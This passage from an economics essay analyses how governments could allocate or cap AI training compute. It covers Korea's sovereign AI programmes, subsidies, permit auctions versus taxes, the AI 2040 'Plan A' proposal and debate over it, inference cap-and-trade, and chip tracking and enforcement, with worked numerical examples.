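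He argued for the change on the grounds that a thousand GPUs per team would not be enough to reach the frontier, and said that both companies and experts had told him Korea should concentrate its resources. 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* summarises a similar point from critics of the existing programme, that it spread compute over too many companies in the early rounds. Equal shares can leave everyone with too little when, as here, a training run has a minimum size. The companies' advice deserves some caution because they could apply for the much larger subsidy they were recommending.

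Concentration also gives the ministry less information about how well a developer uses its GPUs. With three teams, the ministry can see whether one trains a better model than another with the same number of GPUs. If it gives all of them to one venture, it can compare that venture's models only with those of foreign developers, which have very different budgets. It will also find it harder to drop its only frontier developer after poor results than to drop one of three.

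The existing contest will continue alongside the new frontier project. Its third round ends in January, and the ministry will choose the two finalists in mid-February. But the ministry planned to open applications for the frontier project in December, so teams have to decide whether to apply before they know if they have won. The finalists will be able to join the frontier project or adapt their models for particular industries. They may get some priority in the selection, but Ryu has not said how much. He wants to respect the expectations of companies that joined under the old rules without letting this distort the allocation of a much larger sum.

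Academics doubt that Korea needs both programmes. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University said that companies and public bodies would simply use the frontier model if it succeeded (Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). If the teams agree with him, they will see the last round of the contest mainly as a way to qualify for the new project, and winning it could be worth far more to them than another year with 1,000 GPUs. That would strengthen their incentives to tune for the tests.

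The money is not entirely certain either. The frontier investment is to come from a new Future Response Fund. Parliament approved it with the 2027 budget on 2 December but cut its planned spending by 6.4 trillion won (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*).

### Making developers pay part of the cost

The most important difference between the two Korean programmes may be that companies in the frontier project have to match the government's investment with private money. Unlike in the contest, a company that asks for more compute then has to find more money of its own. If every developer in the three-developer example paid half the price of its compute, the market price would double to 0.2 and each would still pay 0.1, so the best allocation would not change. But how much a company can match also depends on its access to capital. Ryu wants startups to have a fair chance, but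 a startup like Motif could hardly match trillions of won without wealthy partners.

The government also plans to buy shares in the companies, so that the public receives part of any profit. This is a little like letting developers pay for compute later out of revenue. It helps companies that are short of cash, and a company that expects large profits gives up more by accepting the money than one that expects none. The state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the investment before it goes ahead, which adds a check on the companies' forecasts that the contest lacked.

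India shares costs in a simpler way. Its national AI programme, approved in 2024, pays up to 40% of eligible users' rent for GPUs in private data centres. At a rent of 0.1, the developers in the example would pay 0.06 with the full subsidy and together want 167 thousand accelerators. If only 100 thousand were available, the government would still have to decide whose requests to approve, but none of the three developers would request several times the whole stock, because each would have to pay most of the rent on what it received.

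Applications for free compute are more open to exaggeration. The US pilot for a National AI Research Resource, which began in 2024, offers free access to researchers whose proposals pass a review. Reviewers can reject a weak idea or an implausible calculation, but they rely on applicants for much of their information about a project's needs. *FAIR-Compute* found that careful reviews are also slow. Requiring even a small payment would give applicants a reason to ask for less, though some university groups could not afford it.

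## Auctioned permits under a limit on total compute

India and South Korea allocate compute that they have bought or subsidised. A government could instead limit total compute and divide it using permits, each letting its holder train on a certain number of accelerators for a quarter.

Suppose the three developers in the example can rent accelerators at 0.04 per thousand. Without a limit, they would rent 125, 75 and 50 thousand, or 250 thousand in all. If the government limits the total to 100 thousand, the shadow price is 0.10. A permit for a thousand accelerators is worth 0.06, the shadow price minus the rent. The limit costs the developers 3.16, after allowing for the rent they save. But the permits are worth 6 in total, so developers may care more about who gets the permits than about the limit.

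### A fixed limit or a tax

The government could instead tax training compute at 0.06 per thousand accelerators and let developers rent as much as they like. If the government knows the developers' value functions, they will again use 100 thousand accelerators. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) explains why the choice between a tax and a limit matters when the government has to act before it knows what the regulated activity is worth.

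Suppose compute is worth 20% more to every developer than the government expected. Developers use 120 thousand accelerators under the tax, but still use 100 thousand under the limit, where the permit price rises to 0.08. The extra 20 thousand would be worth 2.19 to them and cost 0.80 in rent, for a net gain of 1.39. If each extra thousand causes public harm of 0.06, the total harm is 1.20 and the tax is better by 0.19. If the harm instead starts at 0.06 per thousand and rises by 0.005 with each thousand added, the total is 2.20 and the limit is better by 0.81.

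In Weitzman's approximation, the expected advantage of the tax is

σ²(v − h)/(2v²).

Here v is how fast the marginal value of compute falls as the total grows, h is how fast the marginal harm rises, and σ² is the variance of the government's error about marginal value. The tax is better when v is larger than h. In the example, v is about 0.001, so the limit is better when each extra thousand accelerators raises the marginal harm by more than about 0.001.

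Many people who want a limit on AI training compute fear that training beyond some scale would be catastrophic. If the government knew that the danger began at 110 thousand accelerators, a limit would clearly be better than a tax. But nobody knows where such a threshold lies. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 250 thousand accelerators, each extra thousand in that range adds the same half a percentage point to the chance of crossing it. The expected marginal harm is then flat, which favours the tax.

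The better argument for a limit may be that a treaty can enforce it. One government can count another's accelerators, but it cannot easily tell whether the other is refunding a tax through subsidies. A government can combine a limit with a tax by selling extra permits whenever their price reaches a ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.07, total use in the example would rise to 109 thousand.

Most of the AI taxes under discussion in 2026 have purposes other than limiting total compute. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models, partly because automation threatens governments' tax revenue. The news site PYMNTS describes growing interest in a "compute tax" on training as well as running AI. A tax rate set to raise a certain amount of money would keep total compute at a chosen limit only by coincidence.

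### Selling permits or giving them away

If developers can trade permits and take the price of 0.06 as given, how the government issues permits does not affect who ends up using the compute. In the table, C is a newcomer that used 10,000 accelerators before the limit, while A and B used 125,000 and 75,000. Amounts are in thousands of accelerators, and a negative payment is income.

| How the government issues permits | Permits issued to A, B, C | Use by A, B, C | Net payments for permits by A, B, C | Total value |
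|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Sold to the highest bidders | 50, 30, 20 | 3.00, 1.80, 1.20 | 35.76 |
| Equal free grants, tradable | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 50, 30, 20 | 1.00, −0.20, −0.80 | 35.76 |
| Free grants by past use, tradable | 59.5, 35.7, 4.8 | 50, 30, 20 | −0.57, −0.34, 0.91 | 35.76 |
| Equal free grants, not tradable | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 0, 0, 0 | 35.07 |

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, note that emissions trading schemes in the EU, China, California and South Korea give permits away, mainly to keep companies from moving to places with laxer rules. Two common formulas are grandfathering, which gives each company a fixed fraction of its past emissions, and benchmarking, which multiplies a company's output by a standard rate of emissions. Under benchmarking, a steelmaker that pollutes less per tonne than the standard rate has permits left to sell.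 Bornstein and Bedi cite evidence that grandfathering encourages less investment in efficient technology than benchmarking does.

In the first trading period of the EU's carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, power companies received free permits but still raised electricity prices to reflect the permits' market value, because using a permit meant giving up the chance to sell it. Governments had also issued more permits than companies needed, and the permit price fell almost to zero. The EU later made most power companies buy their permits at auction. A developer with free compute permits would have the same reason to charge its customers for them.

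Grandfathering can also make developers use more compute before the limit starts, which speeds up the AI development the limit is meant to slow. Suppose the government announces that each thousand accelerators in use next quarter will bring permits for 400 accelerators in every later quarter. Those permits are worth 0.024 a quarter, so a developer that rents a thousand accelerators for 0.04 just to raise its baseline recovers the money within two quarters. The government can avoid this by choosing a baseline period that has already ended.

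Free grants have an advantage when there are only a few developers. If A has free permits for a third of the stock, it gains less from holding down the price in a uniform-price auction, so it does best by taking 45.1 thousand accelerators instead of 38.2 thousand. The loss in total value shrinks from 0.29 to 0.05. A clinching auction would avoid the loss without free permits.

The government must decide how long permits last. Quarterly permits let the allocation follow new research results, but a developer starting a three-quarter training run needs to know it will have permits to finish, so the government might sell some a year ahead. Emissions schemes also let companies save unused permits for later, which would be risky for training. Under a total limit of 100 thousand accelerators, a developer with permits for 50 thousand each quarter could save them for three quarters and use 200 thousand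 in the fourth, twice the limit for all developers combined.

Permits also make it cheaper to shut out a rival. Keeping a thousand accelerators from a competitor costs a developer 0.10 if it has to rent them as well as buy the permits, but only 0.06 if it can buy the permits and leave them unused. This strengthens the case for capping each holder's share. Cancelling unused permits would also help, although developers might then run filler jobs to keep them.

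### What Plan A would limit

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed plan for limiting compute. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four others wrote the recommendation as a story. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way) and to delay its development until 2040. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

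In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, the two governments set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. They ban the research methods they consider most dangerous and limit the growth of chip and robot production to a factor of four a year. By 2032 the American limit is 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. Companies need permits for both, and a robot permit costs about $200,000.

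Most of the permit fees go to American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend", according to a passage quoted in Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*. The dividend starts at $45,000 per person in 2032 and reaches about $1 million by 2035. Astral Codex Ten gives different figures of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. These sums depend on a forecast of explosive economic growth. Much of the early money probably comes from permits for robots. If the number of robots quadruples to 80 million in a year, permits for the 60 million new ones would raise $12 trillion, or about $45,000 for each of 270 million adults.

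A limit on all chips restricts training less tightly than a limit on training compute, because developers share the chips with companies that only run finished models. If those companies' demand is as large as that of the three developers in the example, the combined cost of rent and permits doubles to 0.20 per thousand accelerators, and the developers get 50 thousand accelerators instead of 100 thousand. If the other companies' demand later fell, developers could double their training without breaking the limit. Plan A relies on its capability ceiling to restrain the developers.

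### The dispute over central planning

Séb Krier, a critic who works at an AI lab, argues that Plan A resembles "the worst versions of dirigiste central planning". In his view, a small elite would cap the world's compute and create "state-administered scarcity rents", meaning income that exists only because the state keeps something scarce. He says that relying on a cap to spread AI more widely is like calling rent control a housing policy. He also fears that a verification system designed to catch cheating governments would do little to stop them from abusing their power.

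The AI Futures Project replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the deal creates no global planner. It argued that more companies would reach the frontier, more countries would have a say, and the public could see the evidence behind regulators' decisions. It also argued that the American government already has great power over AI companies, for example through export controls. In the comments, a co-writer of the plan called cap and trade "the maximally libertarian way to go about this regulation".

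The reply is convincing on how compute would be divided. Under tradable permits, no official has to judge which developer has the better use for an accelerator, so Hayek's objection to central planning has much less force. But officials still have to choose the total, the capability ceiling and the banned research methods, and they can't use a market to check whether they chose well. Calling the system "maximally libertarian" is also too strong, since a tax would leave developers free to decide how much compute to use.

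Krier is right that a limit creates scarcity rents. In the example, they total 6 regardless of who receives them. An auction gives them to the public, which is easier to defend than giving them to the incumbents, but it also gives the government a financial interest in scarcity. If the government halved the limit to 50 thousand accelerators, its permit revenue would rise from 6 to 8. If demand were much more sensitive to price, the government would earn more by loosening the limit. Voters who receive $45,000 a year from permit fees would share the government's interest in maximising revenue, and the limit that does so may be far from the safest one.

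### AI Cap-and-Trade for models in use

Bornstein and Bedi's proposal instead aims to cut emissions from AI and help smaller companies and academics compete. Their limit covers inference, which means running finished models for users, because they fear that limiting model development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research".

Companies above a certain size would receive free annual allowances, measured in units of power:

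allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor.

Output is the number of calculations the company performs, the benchmark is a standard amount of power per calculation, and the assistance factor is normally one. The regulator could raise the factor for a company that uses clean energy or lower it for one that broke the rules. Companies could save or sell unused allowances. For example, if a company needs 20% less power per calculation than the benchmark, its allowance covers 125 calculations for every 100 it performs.

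Their model describes one company that chooses how many calculations, x, to use. More calculations reduce its model's errors, which cost it x⁻ᵏ, where k is positive, but each calculation costs a. The company does best to use

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

Under cap and trade, it also pays a price b for any allowance it has to buy and gives up b by using one it could have sold. Each calculation therefore costs a + b, and the company uses

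x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

This level of use is always lower than before if b is positive, which proves that cap and trade reduces computation. With k at 1, a at 0.01 and b at 0.03, the company cuts its use from 10 units to 5. It is better off than without the scheme if its free allowance covers more than about 6.7 units, and worse off with less.

The proof takes the price of allowances as given, so it does not show that the market would produce a positive price. Suppose every company is like this one and has an allowance of 10. At a price of 0.03, they would all want to sell 5 units and nobody would buy. The price would fall to zero, and each company would go back to using 10. Total use falls only if the regulator issues fewer allowances than companies would otherwise use.

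The formula for free allowances makes that hard to guarantee, because output has no limit. A company that exactly meets the benchmark gets enough allowances for all its calculations, however many it performs. If it expects its allowance to grow in step with its use, it expects to receive the allowances needed for each extra calculation, and the reduction in the theorem disappears. Basing allowances on past output, as the EU does, weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. Bornstein and Bedi expect total computation to fall as the benchmark becomes stricter, but a stricter benchmark may only reduce the power used per calculation.

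Applying the scheme to training would require several changes. If output were still measured in calculations, developers would earn allowances by running larger training jobs, which a limit on training is meant to discourage. Counting finished models would be no better, because one model can be far more valuable than another. The regulator would have to fix the total first and divide it without rewarding current use. It would also have to restrict saving allowances and account for the minimum size of training runs, whereas inference can be cut a little at a time. Limiting only inference might increase training, since developers could move accelerators from one to the other.

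### Tracking chips and checking what they do

Developers will buy permits only if using accelerators without them is risky. In Plan A, the United States and China control the supply of new chips by allowing sales only to licensed customers and sending inspectors to the few factories that can make them. They look for existing chips by checking customer records and searching for data centres that use a lot of power. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. These chips then go to "whitesites", data centres that the other country may inspect, with monitoring equipment that would take one or two years to develop. The project calculates that a secret programme using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

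Consumer chips could become a loophole. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if production of consumer chips looked likely to roughly double from its current level, Plan A would bring them under cap and trade, have makers redesign them so they could not train AI, or both.

Existing tools are much cruder. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes Nvidia's plan to require location checks from specialist cloud companies outside the United States. At best, the checks are accurate to about 20 miles, which could expose a chip smuggled to another continent but could not distinguish between two data centres in the same city. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

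An authority that limits only training also has to distinguish training from other uses, because the same accelerator can serve customers by day and train a model at night. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job for auditors, including its GPU-hours, user, model and data, and publish how much compute they use to improve AI capabilities. Dean and Larsen concede that a determined cheater could defeat simple logs, but think that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. With an error of that size, A could hide about 3 thousand of its 50 thousand accelerators and save 0.18 on permits.

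Evasion also distorts public prices, as well as the cheating developers' reports. Suppose A secretly has 10 thousand accelerators. It needs fewer permits, so it bids less, and the permit price falls from 0.060 to 0.051. Actual use rises to 110 thousand accelerators, with A using 55 thousand, B 33 thousand and C 22 thousand. The government sees weak demand and may conclude that the limit is barely needed. B and C benefit from the lower price, so they may have little reason to report A unless they fear its models.

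No auction would reveal hidden accelerators, because a developer that has them can bid truthfully under VCG, since extra permits are worth less to it. Only inspections and fines can make it declare what it has. If inspectors find a hidden accelerator one time in five, the fine has to be more than five times the permit price. In the example, the fine has to be more than 0.30 per thousand accelerators, or more than 0.80 if the limit is 50 thousand and permits cost 0.16.

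Resale requires a register of who holds each permit, or developers could sell their permits and keep training. The government should also assign each permit to whoever controls the training run, not to the owner of the chips. Otherwise a developer that has reached its ceiling could rent chips from a cloud company that has its own permits. For the same reason, the register has to count a developer, its subsidiaries and its close partners as one holder.

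Even perfect enforcement would limit only compute. If a better algorithm halved the compute needed to train a given model, a limit of 100,000 accelerators would allow as much progress as 200,000 did before. Plan A tries to slow research on algorithms for this reason. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan preferred to let that research continue and restrict the supply of compute much more heavily, which he thought might gain 15 to 30 years.

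Others want to limit capability directly. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text, but Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in December that this measure is easy to game. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Neither proposal allocates anything among developers.

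### The missing rules for dividing permits

Cap and trade fixes total compute and lets companies trade permits, but it does not determine how the government first sells the permits or how trading sets a price. *AI Cap-and-Trade* includes no rule for finding the price. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, credits the plan with detailed measures for making compute use visible to governments, but makes the broader objection that the deal has "no actual decision procedures".

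The rule for selling permits determines whether the scheme converges and whether developers report truthfully. A clinching auction would achieve both if returns to compute diminish and developers do not care how much compute their rivals get. Returns may not diminish for large training runs, and competing developers may care about their rivals' compute, so the government would also need to allow package bids and cap each holder's share.

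The government would also have to decide how each year's limit depends on earlier bids. If it raised the limit whenever permits were expensive, developers would have a reason to bid more than permits are worth to them. Announcing the limits several years ahead would remove that incentive, but it would also make the government slower to respond to new evidence about the danger.

An international limit has to be divided between countries before any of them can sell permits. Suppose A is in one country and B and C are in another. If the treaty gives A's country 60 thousand accelerators and the other 40 thousand, permits cost 0.043 in A's country and 0.085 in the other, and total value is 0.20 below the maximum. Trade between the countries would remove the loss, but rival governments might forbid it for security reasons. A treaty body could instead move part of the quota each year to the country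 with the higher permit price, much as Kornai and Liptak's planners moved labour between sectors. But a government could then push up its permit price, and so win a larger quota, by buying permits at its own auction and leaving them unused.
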